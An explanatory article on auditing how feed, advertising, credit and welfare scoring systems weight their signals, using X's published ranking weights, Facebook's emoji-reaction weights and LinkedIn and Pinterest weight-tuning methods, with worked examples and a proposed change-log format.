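# Auditing How Automated Decision Systems Weight Their Signals, Once or Continuously

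## How signals become a score and an order

An automated decision system is software that takes in information about a person, a post or an application and returns a decision, or a number on which someone bases a decision. Examples include social media feeds, advertising systems, credit models and the risk scores that welfare offices use to pick claims for investigation. Most of these systems combine many measurements into one score, then either sort by the score or compare it with a cut-off. A signal is any measured or predicted quantity that the system uses to reach the score, and some signals count for far more than others. Auditing the weighting means finding out, without having built the system, which signals affect the decision most. This is hard partly because dozens of signals may feed models that no outsider can run, and partly because operators keep changing the weights.

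Feeds are the easiest place to learn how signals become a score and an order, because the social network X (formerly Twitter) has published much of its ranking code. In August 2026, it published the parameters that weight the signals (Kumari, *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*).

### The stages of a feed

A feed has to turn a very large pool of posts into a short list. In *How Platform Recommenders Work*, Thorburn, Bengani and Stray describe the usual design, drawing on company blog posts, papers by platform staff, journalism and leaked documents. Automated filters first remove material the platform does not want to recommend. A fast, rough method then cuts the pool to about 500 plausible candidates. A slower model scores each candidate for the particular viewer, the system sorts them by score, and a last pass adjusts the order so that the viewer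 does not get too many posts on the same topic.

*A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) follows a single post through X's 2025 code. The post is a reply by an author who has a paid blue checkmark and whom the viewer does not follow. A service that merges about 35 sources of posts from strangers adds it to a pool of some 1,700 candidates. Fixed rules check that the post is less than 48 hours old, is not a duplicate and has not already been seen by the viewer. Other services attach information: the author's checkmark, a measure of how close the post is to the viewer's interests and, if X has switched the feature on, labels from Grok, X's language model. A ranking model then estimates 15 probabilities, one for each thing the viewer might do with the post, and the code calculates their weighted sum. The code multiplies this score by 0.75 because the post is a reply and by 0.75 again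 because it comes from a stranger, which reduces it to 0.5625 of its original value (under the code's default values, which X can override). Filters may still remove the post if Grok has labelled it as spam, gore, adult or violent. If they don't, it goes into the timeline with advertisements and account suggestions.

### The additive scoring rule

The formula that turns the probabilities into one number is the scoring rule. On X, and in outline on every major platform that Thorburn and colleagues could find information about, its core is a sum:

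S = w1·p1 + w2·p2 + … + wK·pK

Here p1 might be the predicted probability that this viewer will like this post, p2 the probability of a reply, and so on through K possible actions. Each w is a nominal weight, the number by which the system multiplies the corresponding probability. Weights can be negative, so a likely mute or report lowers the score. Counts of K differ. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's AI-assisted reading of the August 2026 code, puts it at about sixty. *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, Mick's AI-assisted reading some months later, counts 31 scores.

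Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, distinguish estimating the probabilities in this formula from setting the weights. The estimates are forecasts that can turn out accurate or inaccurate, but the weights reflect the platform's judgement of how much a reply is worth compared with a like, which no test of predictive accuracy can settle.

Suppose two invented posts compete for the same viewer's attention, and only likes and replies count. The model gives post A a 10% chance of a like and a 1.0% chance of a reply, and post B a 4% chance of a like and a 1.5% chance of a reply. The weights are X's own. Li and Gao give the 2023 values as 0.5 for a like and 13.5 for a reply, and report that X had cut the reply weight to 5.0 by August 2026. The like weight was still 0.5 that month, according to both *A Like Is Worth 0.5* and The Space Lab's *X Phoenix Algorithm 2026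 Just Revealed What Gets Reach* (2026).

| Reply weight | Score of post A | Score of post B | Shown first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.0 (August 2026) | 0.050 + 0.050 = 0.100 | 0.020 + 0.075 = 0.095 | A |
| 6.0 (break-even) | 0.050 + 0.060 = 0.110 | 0.020 + 0.090 = 0.110 | tie |
| 13.5 (2023) | 0.050 + 0.135 = 0.185 | 0.020 + 0.2025 = 0.2225 | B |

The posts, the viewer and the predictions are the same in every row. A's advantage in likes is worth 0.5 × 0.06 = 0.03. B's advantage in replies is worth 0.005 times the reply weight, so B overtakes A once that weight passes 6.

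The order of A and B depends on the ratio between the weights. Doubling both weights doubles both scores and leaves the order unchanged. Li and Gao prove more generally that any rule that trades one kind of engagement for another at a fixed rate produces the same order as exactly one set of additive weights that sum to 1. In the example, A leads as long as a reply carries less than twelve times the weight of a like. The ratio was 27 in 2023 and 10 in August 2026. An auditor who watches only the reply weight can therefore miss a change in the like weight that affects the order. Mick gives the like weight as 0.708 around the start of December 2026, which would raise the break-even reply weight from 6 to about 8.5.

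The weights multiply estimated probabilities, not counts of what people have already done. In the August 2026 code, a report has a weight of −234 and a like has a weight of 0.5, which soon led to the claim that one report cancels 468 likes. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* explains that this is wrong because the formula uses the chance that this particular viewer will report this particular post, and reports are far rarer than likes. Even a small chance of a report can still change the order, though. If the viewer has a one-in-ten-thousand chance of reporting post A, its score drops by 0.0234, to 0.0766, which puts B first.

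A change of weights probably reorders a real feed less than two hand-picked posts suggest. Li and Gao trained their own version of X's ranking model on posts about the 2024 US election and applied the August 2026 weights to it. The new order correlated at 0.995 with the order under the 2023 weights, where 1 would mean no change. This was a simulation with four predicted actions, so it can't show how much the order changed on X itself. But the result fits the arithmetic, since new weights swap posts that have similar scores and different mixes of engagement, as A and B do, and leave most other pairs in the same order. A signal's effective weight is how far it actually moves the order, which can differ considerably from its nominal weight.

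Then come the rules that apply after the sum. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* finds five of them in the August 2026 code:

- Posts whose negative predictions outweigh the positive ones drop into a narrow band just above zero.
- One little-seen post by a small account may get a lift to around slot 15 or 16.
- A second post by the same author keeps 62.5% of its score, a third 43.75%, and so on down to a floor of 25%.
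- Posts from accounts that the viewer does not follow keep 75%, and so do replies and reposts from accounts that the viewer does follow.
- A last reshuffle spreads out posts that resemble each other.

After these adjustments, a separate set of visibility rules allows the post, puts it behind a warning or drops it, and the rules are stricter for posts by strangers. Suppose post A comes from a stranger and post B is an original post from an account the viewer follows. The adjustments lower A's score from 0.100 to 0.075, so B ranks first at the August 2026 weights. An auditor who knew every weight and probability but not the adjustments would have predicted the wrong order.

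Twitter's 2023 formula multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by two to four. In *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan warned against reading this as two to four times the audience. A score matters only relative to the scores of the posts it competes with, so doubling it may move a post above hundreds of others or above none.

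### Three things that people call signals

People use "signal" to mean three different things, which causes trouble for auditors. It can mean an input feature, which is a fact the model receives, such as the author's checkmark, the age of the post, or what the viewer has recently engaged with. It can mean a predicted outcome, such as the 1.5% chance of a reply, which the scoring rule multiplies by a weight. It can also mean a training outcome, which is the record of what past viewers did, from which the model learned to predict.

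*Exploring Tradeoffs in Ranking and Recommendation Algorithms* (Arcamona, Bartolo and colleagues, 2023) lists recency and survey responses as signals alongside engagement. In a pipeline like X's, a post's age would be an input feature or the basis of a filter, while a survey answer would more naturally be an outcome that a model learns to predict.

A list of weights like X's covers only predicted outcomes. Bekavac and Mayer found that the 2023 code multiplied the scores of checkmarked authors by 4 for viewers who followed them and by 2 for everyone else. In the 2025 code those multipliers no longer run, and the checkmark is instead an input feature of the ranking model, so it has no weight on the list. It may still raise or lower a post's score, by an amount that nobody outside X can see. The list therefore can't show whether X has stopped favouring paying users.

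A change in the outcome a model is trained on is even harder to spot. In October 2026, according to Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm*, X's owner announced a retrieval model (which picks the posts to be ranked) trained to find posts that people read to the end. Such a model could change which posts reach the ranking stage without any change to the weights in the scoring rule.

### A cut-off in place of a feed

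Lending systems have the same parts. The input features include missed payments and how much of an existing credit limit the applicant is using. The predicted outcome is default, and the training outcome is whether earlier borrowers fell behind. A traditional credit scorecard, however, attaches its weights directly to the input features, because it has only one outcome to predict. The additive rule still holds, with measured facts in place of the probabilities.

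Suppose a lender starts every applicant at 600 points, subtracts 40 for each missed payment in the past year and 1 for each percentage point of the credit limit in use, and approves anyone with at least 540. Applicant C has missed one payment and uses 10% of the limit, so C scores 550 and gets the loan. Applicant D has missed none but uses 70%, so D scores 530 and is refused. If the lender raises the penalty for a missed payment from 40 to 55, C's score falls to 535, which is too low for the loan but still higher than D's.

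In a feed, that change would not have affected the order of C and D. With a cut-off, the decision can change even when the order does not, so the auditor needs the starting points and the cut-off as well as the ratios between weights. These systems also have rules that apply after scoring. A lender may turn away anyone under 18 whatever their score, or send borderline cases to a member of staff.

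A benefit-risk score, which a welfare office uses to choose claims to investigate, is calculated in the same way, but a high score counts against the claimant because it leads to an investigation. If the office investigates every claim above a fixed score, it is using a cut-off. If it has staff for 200 home visits a month and picks the 200 highest scores, it is using an order, and whether a claimant gets a visit depends partly on the other claims that month. Similarly, when a lender has a fixed sum to lend, whether an applicant gets a loan depends partly on who else applies.

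So order matters wherever there is less of something than people could use, such as inspectors' time, loan money or attention. Attention is severely limited on feeds. The average X user sees 20 to 30 feed posts a day, according to Social Media Today's *X Publishes AI-Powered Algorithm Code*, while Bekavac and Mayer describe about 1,700 candidate posts for a single opening of the timeline. Arcamona and colleagues, several of whom worked at Instagram, write that people were missing 70% of the posts in their feeds when Instagram introduced ranking.

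By a rough calculation, a post's chance of being seen falls steeply as it moves down the order. *Pareto Optimal Re-ranking with Semi-Automated Content Credibility Detection* (2026) describes viewers by a parameter λ, which is 0.8 for someone who sees 5 posts on average and 0.95 for someone who sees 20. These averages fit if λ is the probability that a viewer scrolls on after each post, since 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 and 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20. If so, the first viewer has about a 13% chance of reaching the tenth post and a 1.4% chance of reaching the twentieth. For the second viewer, the chances are about 63% and 38%.

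Some evidence suggests that ranking also affects what people think. Nature Asia's *X's algorithm may influence political attitudes* (2026), a press summary of research with nearly 5,000 X users, reports that turning on the ranked feed may shift political opinions in a more conservative direction, and that the effects persisted after people went back to a chronological feed. The research compared ranking with no ranking, so an auditor cannot tell from it which signal was responsible.

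### What an audit asks, and when

In an audit, someone who did not build the system examines it against stated criteria and reports a finding. An engineer who tests her own ranking change is not auditing it, though a separate department in the same company might qualify as an auditor. Bekavac and Mayer contrast their work with SMACTR, a framework that Raji and colleagues wrote for organisations that audit their own systems before deployment. SMACTR assumes access to design documents and to engineers who answer questions, whereas Bekavac and Mayer had only part of the code and nobody to ask.

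Monitoring is the operator's continuous measurement of its own system. An auditor may use it as evidence, provided they also check whether the operator measured the right thing. The kinds of audit differ mainly in when they happen, and therefore in what an auditor can learn from each.

| Kind of examination | When it happens | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | All the time, by the operator | Is the system behaving as its operator expects? |
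| Pre-deployment check | Once, before a system or a new version goes into use | Does this version meet the criteria before it affects anyone? |
| Scheduled audit | At fixed intervals, such as every year or every four months | Does the system still meet the criteria at this date? |
| Continuous audit | While the system runs, with automatic collection and testing of evidence | Is the system meeting the criteria on the cases now going through it? |
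| Change-triggered audit | After a defined event, such as a new model version or a changed weight | Did this change affect whether the system meets the criteria? |

A continuous audit can look much like monitoring and may use the same data stream, but an audit has criteria set in advance, an examiner who did not build the system, and a finding that other people can read.

Suppose the criterion for posts A and B is that the one more likely to start a conversation should come first. A pre-deployment check at the 2023 weights passes because B leads. Then the reply weight falls to 5.0, and A leads. A scheduled audit detects this only at its next date. A continuous audit detects it after enough similar pairs appear in the wrong order. A change-triggered audit starts as soon as the weight changes, if reply-weight changes are on its list of triggers. If the like weight had risen instead and wasn't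 on the list, the audit would not have started.

The weights can change quickly enough that it matters whether a system is audited once or continuously. Mick records the weight that X gives a predicted "not interested" tap as −43.2 in August 2026, −47.52 in late September, −52.272 in mid-October, −53.07 in early November and −55.72 about a month later. A yearly audit in that period would have examined only one of those five values.

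## How weights are set, and why no single decision can be pointed to

Companies choose weights in four main ways. They can set them by hand. They can compare a few candidate values in an A/B test, which gives a random group of users the changed version and everyone else the old one. They can use a statistical procedure called Bayesian optimisation to search for good values automatically. Some now train a model that outputs different weights for every request.

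### Setting weights by hand

Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) report in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Ranking Utility Tuning in the Ad Recommender System* that a leadership team from several departments at Pinterest, an image-sharing platform, traditionally chose the weights in the formula that ranks advertisements. Every user got the same weights until somebody changed them. Yang and colleagues say this approach is still popular because people can understand it, but that teams often tune the weights without clearly stating what they are maximising. There are also too many combinations to try. Pinterest's formula has ten or more adjustable numbers, and ten numbers with ten possible values each allow ten billion settings.

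Facebook's record suggests that the reasons for weights can be hard to establish even when people set them by hand. These weights should be the easiest to audit, since a person picked each number and presumably had a reason.

### Facebook's reaction weights, 2017 to 2020

Facebook users can respond to a post with a like or with emoji reactions such as love, haha, wow, sad and angry. In *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (2021), Merrill and Oremus used internal company documents to trace how many likes each emoji counted for in the feed formula. Nieman Lab (2021) reported that the documents were sent to the US Securities and Exchange Commission with at least one employee's name blacked out.

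| Period | Angry | Love and sad | Haha and wow |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 2017 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| From 2018 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 2020, before September | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| From September 2020 | 0 | 2 | no further change reported |

In 2017, Facebook was worried that people were posting and talking to each other less. It gave emoji reactions more weight than likes, reasoning that choosing an emoji takes an extra step and so shows a stronger response. The company also tended to put high weights on new features it wanted people to use. It told the news site Mashable that reactions counted "a little more than likes".

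An employee warned early on that favouring controversial posts could let in more spam and clickbait, and a colleague agreed this was possible. In 2019, Facebook's data scientists confirmed that posts with many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxic material or low-quality news. That April, the company introduced a way to demote posts with an unusual share of angry reactions. By July, a proposal was circulating to cut the weight of several emoji to that of a like or to zero. Another proposal late in the year would have kept love and sad at four likes because they seemed safer.

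These proposals needed senior managers to accept that different emotions could have different weights. At the last minute, the company dropped the plan to apply them worldwide. An employee later wrote that "the voice of caution won out", referring to the choice not to distinguish between emotions. The article doesn't name the person who made that choice. Staff raised the idea again, but the weights stayed the same until 2020, when the company lowered them after more research found that people disliked getting angry reactions on their own posts.

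Angry reactions were a small signal overall. A 2020 document gives 429 million angry reactions a week, against 11 billion love reactions and 63 billion likes. If each angry or love reaction counted as four likes, a week's angry reactions would be worth about 1.7 billion likes and its love reactions 44 billion. These totals are rough because the formula uses predicted reactions. The harm came from where the angry reactions were concentrated, so someone who looked at site-wide averages could reasonably have thought that the angry weight hardly mattered.

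Other parts of the formula interacted in ways that staff discovered only later. An average post scored a few hundred, but the score had no upper limit, and some posts reached a billion. Facebook's penalty for suspect posts halved the score, so a suspect post that had scored a billion still had 500 million and stayed at the top. The teams that set the boosts and the team that set the penalty could each have had good reasons for their numbers.

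After Facebook cut the weight on angry reactions to zero, its data scientists found that users got less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence, with no loss of activity. It's hard to know how much of this was due to that change, because Facebook also raised the weights on love and sad reactions at the same time and stopped counting single-character comments, which had each been worth 15 likes.

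### Choosing between values with A/B tests

Weights can also change with much less argument, when an engineer tries a few values on live users and keeps the one that works best. LinkedIn used to set its feed's click weight this way. Varela and Li (2020), in *Autotuning for Multi-Objective Optimization on LinkedIn’s Feed Ranking*, explain that a higher click weight favours items that people open, such as job recommendations, over posts that they like, comment on or share. In a typical round, engineers tried four click weights over five days, using up to 10% of the site's traffic. If none was good enough, they started again.

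The results were noisy. Clicks per feed visit could change by 12% from one day to the next, because people use LinkedIn differently on a Friday than on a Wednesday. Letham, Karrer and colleagues (2018) report in *Efficient tuning of online systems using Bayesian optimization* that a single test at Facebook could take a week or longer. They add that engineers who tune by hand usually adjust one number at a time. That can miss the best combination, because the right value for one weight may depend on another.

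An A/B test also estimates only whether the new version beats the current one on the metrics the team chose. If the current version already relies heavily on one signal, that reliance is part of the baseline and isn't itself tested.

### How Bayesian optimisation picks the next setting

Bayesian optimisation replaces the engineer's guesses about which values to test. It uses the results so far to build a model of how each outcome depends on the weights, then uses the model to choose the next test. The model is usually a Gaussian process, which gives an estimate and a margin of uncertainty for every setting, including untested ones. It assumes that similar settings have similar results.

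LinkedIn put a system of this kind into its feed in 2018. *Online parameter selection for web-based ranking problems* (2018), a summary of the paper by Agarwal and colleagues, describes a score that adds up three predictions: that the member will like, comment on or share something, that they will be active on the feed, and that they will apply for a job. The last two have adjustable weights. Gupta and Ouyang (2020), in *Rise of the Machines*, describe a similar system for LinkedIn's notifications. Taken together, they give these steps:

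1. People choose the metric to raise, the limits on other metrics, and the range of weights to search. For the feed, LinkedIn wanted more likes, comments and shares, with no other metric falling by more than 1%.
2. The system serves settings from all over the range. A calculation on each member's ID determines which setting they get, so the feed doesn't jump around when they reload the page.
3. After an hour, the system works out each metric for every setting it served.
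4. It fits a Gaussian process to each metric.
5. It draws many plausible curves from each process. For each draw, it finds the setting with the best main metric after a penalty for any limit that the setting breaks. The share of draws that a setting wins is its estimated probability of being the best.
6. For the next hour, it serves settings in proportion to those probabilities. It also serves a few at random from the whole range.
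7. It repeats steps 3 to 6 until one small region is clearly ahead, searches that region more finely, and stops when it finds no further improvement.

This method of drawing curves and favoring the settings that do best on them is called Thompson sampling. The random settings in step 6 guard against stopping too early. In one published run, the system seemed to be settling after 15 rounds, but one more random sample revealed a better setting elsewhere, and the result was stable by round 30. LinkedIn reported that 36 hours of this search produced better results than the best setting engineers had found by hand in seven days.

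While the search runs, there is no single set of weights to inspect. Two members who open LinkedIn at the same moment may get feeds ranked with different weights, and either member's weights may change an hour later.

Facebook used a different rule to choose the next test. Letham, Karrer and colleagues define the improvement from a new setting x as max(0, f(x) − f(x*)), where f is the metric and x* is the best setting so far. Since f(x) is uncertain, the system calculates the expected improvement:

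EI = (μ − f*)·Φ(z) + σ·φ(z), where z = (μ − f*)/σ

Here μ is the model's estimate for the new setting, σ is the standard deviation of that estimate, and f* is the best result so far. Φ and φ are the cumulative probability and the density of the standard normal distribution. Suppose the best setting so far has raised the metric by 1.0%. The model's estimate is 1.1% for setting P, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points, and 0.8% for setting Q, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. The expected improvement is about 0.11 points for P and 0.23 for Q, so the system tests Q. Some users then get weights that the model predicts will be worse than the current best, because those weights might turn out to be much better.

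(This version assumes that the best result so far is known exactly. Letham, Karrer and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Bayesian Optimization with Noisy Experiments*, extend it to noisy tests. They used the extended version to tune six numbers in the stage of a Facebook ranking system that gathers content. After 31 scattered settings, the method proposed three more, and one of these beat everything before it without breaking the limit on a second metric.)

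Letham and Bakshy (2019), in *Bayesian Optimization for Policy Search via Online-Offline Experimentation*, applied the method to the weights and rules that combine predictions in Facebook's News Feed. In one case, they tuned 13 numbers together under three limits, using 40 live tests and 160 simulator runs. Most of the starting settings broke at least one limit, and none of the rest beat the weights that people had tuned by hand, but the later settings did. An engineer could explain the goal and limits of such a search, but could probably give no reason for the value of, say, the seventh number except that it was part of the combination that worked.

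Tuning can also change the objective. When Varela and Li automated LinkedIn's click weight, they set out to maximise likes, comments and shares while keeping clicks at their old level, but the measure of likes, comments and shares was too noisy to use. They reasoned that a higher click weight raises clicks and lowers the other actions, so the best allowed setting must be the one where clicks exactly match the old level. They therefore tuned only for unchanged clicks. This was sensible, but it relies on clicks and the other actions continuing to move in opposite directions. If a later model broke that pattern, the tuner could not detect it.

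The method is still in use. *Baseline and Incremental* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Instagram tunes its feed weights by Bayesian optimisation on live users.

### Different weights for every request

The methods described so far mostly produce one set of weights for all users. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model to choose actions that earn a high reward, can instead pick weights for each visit. *GRADE* (2025) describes a general move towards this approach in recommendation, but says many existing systems search the possible weights inefficiently. *SaFRO* (2026) applies the approach to short-video search, with weights that depend on the user and the query.

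Yang and colleagues built such a system for Pinterest's advertisements. For each ad request, the model takes in information such as the user's age, gender, location and past activity, and the time of day. It outputs the weights for that request and the minimum expected revenue an ad needs to compete. In a live test, click-through was 9.7% higher on traffic that used the system than under manual tuning.

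The designers still choose the weights in the model's reward, which is expected revenue plus a weighted sum of the chances of a click, a click that lasts more than 30 seconds, and a conversion such as a purchase. They also fix the range for each ranking weight, allow ten values within it, and tie related weights so that they change together.

Pinterest uses a more limited version on its home feed, which Zhou, He and colleagues (2026) describe in *A Production-Ready RL Framework for Personalized Utility Tuning with Pareto Sweeping*. The model controls only the two weights that contribute most to the score: one for saving a post and one for seeing related posts. Each has seven allowed values, so there are 49 possible pairs. For each request, the model estimates the chance of at least one save, Q(save), and of at least one related view, Q(related), under every pair. It then picks the pair with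 the highest value of

α·Q(related) + (1 − α)·Q(save)

where α is a number between 0 and 1 that people choose. Suppose that for some request one pair gives an 8% chance of a save and a 24% chance of a related view, while another gives 5% and 30%. At α = 0.5, they score 0.160 and 0.175, so the second pair wins. At α = 0.2, they score 0.112 and 0.100, and the first pair wins. Somebody who edits α can therefore change the weights on a great many requests at once, without retraining anything.

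An auditor can therefore no longer describe the system with a list of weights. Two users can get different weights even if no change was recorded between their visits. In the advertising system, age and gender help determine the weights.

### How a fixed weight changes its effect

A weight can stay the same while its effect changes, because companies retrain the models whose predictions it multiplies. Zhou and colleagues point out that Pinterest refreshes its ranking model often while people treat the weights as long-lived constants, so weights that suited an earlier model can stop suiting the current one. Varela and Li add that training involves randomness, so retraining alone can change which click weight works best.

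In the worked example of X's formula, post A led post B by 0.100 to 0.095 at the August 2026 weights. If a retrained model raised every reply estimate by a quarter, A's score would rise to 0.1125 and B's to 0.11375, putting B ahead. Raising the reply weight from 5.0 to 6.25 would have the same effect, so a finding about the weights can become outdated even if nobody has changed them.

A feed's own output also affects its later rankings, because its model is trained on what people do with the posts it shows them and gets little data about the rest. Suppose conversation posts and news posts start with equal space, and a higher reply weight then gives conversation posts four slots out of five. The next round of training will have four times as many records of conversation posts as of news posts. The model will get better at finding conversation posts that people respond to, and its estimates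 for news will rest on less evidence. The people who post adapt too. Merrill and Oremus note that publishers and politicians who wanted an audience on Facebook were bound to notice which kinds of posts did well.

Letham and Bakshy found signs of this limit in Facebook's simulator, which used models trained on behaviour under the existing weights. Its forecasts tracked live results, but the errors grew as the tested settings got further from the existing ones. They attribute part of the error to that training data and part to user behaviour the simulator left out. Pinterest partly avoids the problem by serving some home-feed requests with randomly chosen weight pairs, so the model can learn about pairs it would not have picked.

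### Six approved changes and one result that nobody approved

Suppose a feed uses three signals. On an average post, likes contribute 60 points to the score, clicks 30 and replies 10. The company requires senior approval for a change only if it moves any weight by more than half its current value. The table shows an invented year.

| Change | Likes | Clicks | Replies | Replies' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
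| Start | 60 | 30 | 10 | 10% |
| Growth team raises the reply weight by half after an A/B test | 60 | 30 | 15 | 14% |
| Retrained model predicts a third more replies | 60 | 30 | 20 | 18% |
| Anti-spam team halves the like weight because of fake likes | 30 | 30 | 20 | 25% |
| Automatic tuner raises the reply weight by half | 30 | 30 | 30 | 33% |
| News team halves the click weight to reduce clickbait | 30 | 15 | 30 | 40% |
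| Automatic tuner raises the reply weight by half again | 30 | 15 | 45 | 50% |

Replies began as the smallest of the three signals and now count for as much as the other two together. Every change followed the rule and had a reasonable purpose. Two of the teams weren't thinking about replies, and the retraining didn't alter any weight.

An auditor who looked only at the history of the reply weight would find that it had risen to about 3.4 times its first value. Relative to everything else in the score, though, the contribution of replies rose ninefold, from 10 against 90 to 45 against 45. (Shares of an average score are only a rough measure. They show influence over the order if each signal varies between posts roughly in proportion to its average.)

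Limits on other metrics can loosen in the same way. LinkedIn's tuner allowed secondary metrics to fall by up to 1%. If a company measures that 1% against whichever version is running at the time, a metric could fall by 9.6% over ten rounds, even though each round stays within the limit.

### Did anybody decide?

A company with a history like this could tell an auditor that nobody chose the result. It could explain that one person picked the first weight, many engineers ran tests, a program selected later values, retraining changed their effect, and users adapted to all of it. That can be quite an accurate description. LinkedIn intended tens of engineers to use its tuner, and Gupta and Ouyang subtitled their talk on it "Removing the Human-in-the-loop".

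People can still be responsible for the weights, because they make identifiable decisions in every system described above. They choose the objective, which at Pinterest means the weights in the reward and at LinkedIn meant the preference for likes, comments and shares. They also choose the guardrail metrics, which measure outcomes that a change should not harm, and decide how much harm to allow. Gupta and Ouyang state that LinkedIn set its thresholds to permit a small drop.

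People also set the range of weights that the tuner searches, which rules out every weight outside it. Varela and Li first set the range for the click weight at 0 to 0.005, based on values that engineers had used before, then widened it because the results were mostly noise.

The last decision is whether to launch. Letham, Karrer and colleagues wrote in their 2017 paper that when the choice could have lasting effects, teams often preferred to pick the final setting themselves. Some systems launch a setting without anyone picking it. LinkedIn's automated tuner could search for a new click weight and put it into live use within two days. Somebody still decided to let the tuner launch its own results, and an auditor can ask who that was and what checks they required.

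Facebook's record supports this reply. In 2019, the company had a specific proposal and evidence from its own data scientists, and it turned the proposal down. That was a decision even though it left every weight unchanged, and a history that recorded only changes would omit it.

Still, that answer leaves out the rule that allowed this to happen. In the invented year, each team could produce the approval for its own change, but no team approved, or would have approved, a feed in which replies made up half the score. An auditor can find the rule, which limited each change but not the total, and can reasonably ask the person or committee that wrote it to explain it. They decided how the company's priorities could change, even though there may have been no single moment when the company decided what those priorities were.

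### What a change log must hold

An auditor needs a change log, a dated record of every change that could affect the score, to reconstruct how the weights were set. The code's history isn't enough. Narayanan points out in a commentary for the Knight First Amendment Institute that Twitter's 2023 code release did not contain the weights, because the company adjusted them often and stored them separately. Twitter had to publish them in another file, which it updated soon afterwards.

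| What to record | Why an auditor needs it |
|---|---|
| Old and new values of every weight, later adjustment and cut-off, with the time and the users affected | The order depends on several numbers together, so the history of one weight can mislead |
| The version of each prediction model, with its predictions for a fixed set of posts before and after retraining | Retraining can act like a change of weight |
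| The objective, the guardrails, and the version against which the company measures any drop | Small permitted drops can add up |
| The search range and the result of every setting tested, including the rejected ones | The range and the rejected settings show which alternatives were open |
| Who proposed, approved or refused each change, and on what evidence | A refusal can matter as much as a change |
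| Each signal's share of the score, compared with a fixed earlier date | Comparisons with last month's version can hide a large total |

The second and last rows would have been the most useful in the invented year. The second would show that the retrained model predicted a third more replies. The last would show replies at 50%, up from 10% originally, and a company could require senior approval whenever that gap passed some limit.

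Automatic tuning can make parts of the log easier to keep, since the tuner needs much of the same information. LinkedIn's notification system tracks members' activity together with the setting each received. It assigns settings by a fixed calculation on the member's ID, so someone with the stored probabilities for a given hour could work out which weights any member got.

Weights that differ by request require more detailed records. On Pinterest's home feed, the same model, inputs and α always give the same pair of weights, so the company could store these and recalculate the weights later. During random exploration, it also has to store the pair it used and the probability of choosing that pair. Without that probability, nobody can properly estimate from the records how a different choice would have performed. The inputs include a user's recent activity, so a log complete enough to replay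 a decision will hold a lot of personal data.

Engineers have their own reasons to want such records. Zhou and colleagues complain that manual tuning at Pinterest could take weeks or months and was hard to reproduce. Yang and colleagues reported in 2025 that they had already tested their advertising system on live users but were still building its logging and alerting tools.

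## Auditing weights with access to code, settings and logs

An auditor with inside access can read the code that calculates the score, the settings that hold the weights, and the logs of past decisions. The auditor lists the signals, reads their weights, and reruns logged decisions to check that the code reproduces them. Then the auditor removes or alters one signal at a time and counts how many positions or outcomes change.

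An auditor who lists only one weight per signal would misjudge some posts, because the same signal can count differently depending on the post and the viewer. In X's August 2026 code, a predicted reply normally has a weight of 5, but *A Like Is Worth 0.5* notes that X adds 15 for an original post when the viewer and the author follow each other. Foreground Digital's *X published the real rules of reach* (2026) adds that a video shorter than ten seconds gets no credit for a predicted video view, whatever the weight on that signal.

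### Replaying decisions and removing signals

To replay a decision, the auditor runs the logged inputs through the code with the weights that applied at the time. If the posts come out in a different order, either the log or the code is incomplete, and the auditor can't rely on any further test until someone finds the gap.

Part of this is easier on X because its ranking model scores each candidate without reference to the others, as X (2026) explains in the notes to its May release. An auditor can therefore rescore a single post and should get the same number. But *A Like Is Worth 0.5* reports that X stores up to 750 scored posts for three minutes and may reuse them when the viewer refreshes, and that it can reorder posts after ranking to keep advertisements next to suitable material. The log therefore also has to show whether a request used stored scores and what the order was before the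 advertisements went in.

Once the replay works, the auditor can start removing signals. The table shows four invented posts under three of X's August 2026 weights: 0.5 for a like, 5 for a reply and 20 for copying the post's link. The first three columns of numbers give each weight times the predicted probability of that action. Post E, for example, has a 12% chance of a like, which contributes 0.5 × 0.12 = 0.060.

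| Post | Likes | Replies | Copied links | Score and rank | Rank without likes | Rank without replies | Rank without copied links |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 0.060 | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.100 (1) | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| F | 0.025 | 0.050 | 0.010 | 0.085 (2) | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| G | 0.050 | 0.010 | 0.020 | 0.080 (3) | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| H | 0.010 | 0.035 | 0.020 | 0.065 (4) | 2 | 4 | 4 |

Removing likes moves all four posts. Removing replies swaps F and G, and removing copied links moves none of them, although copied links have by far the largest weight.

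In a real audit, auditors would repeat this over thousands of logged requests. They might count how many posts enter or leave the top 20, since few viewers scroll much further. For a lender, they would count the decisions that change between approval and refusal. It's also worth changing a weight by about 10%, because operators adjust weights far more often than they delete signals.

Removing an input feature, such as the author's checkmark, is harder because the model requires some value for it. The auditor can give every author the same value, which shows how much the current model uses the checkmark. Or the operator can retrain the model without the checkmark, which shows whether the system needs it. The two tests can give different results because a retrained model may recover most of the same information from follower counts.

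### Nominal and effective weight

Copied links did so little in the example because their predicted probabilities hardly varied between posts. A signal separates two posts by its weight times the difference between their values, so a simple first measure of effective weight is

effective weight = size of the nominal weight × spread of the signal

The spread is usually the standard deviation, which is roughly how far a typical value lies from the average. If copied links have a weight of 20 and a spread of 0.0005, their effective weight is 0.010. Likes with a weight of 0.5 and a spread of 0.05 have an effective weight of 0.025. Likes therefore move posts' scores two and a half times as far apart as copied links do, though their nominal weight is one-fortieth as large.

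The weights in the next table come from X's August 2026 code, but the spreads are invented.

| Predicted signal | Nominal weight | Spread | Effective weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report | −234 | 0.00005 | 0.012 |
| Copied link | 20 | 0.0005 | 0.010 |
| Like | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| Time on the post | 0.004 per second | 10 seconds | 0.040 |

Time on the post has the smallest nominal weight but the largest effective weight, because the code counts it in seconds while the other three signals are probabilities.

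The auditor should measure the spread among posts ranked in the same request. If a viewer is equally likely to like every candidate post, likes cannot affect the order of that viewer's feed, even if that probability varies widely between viewers.

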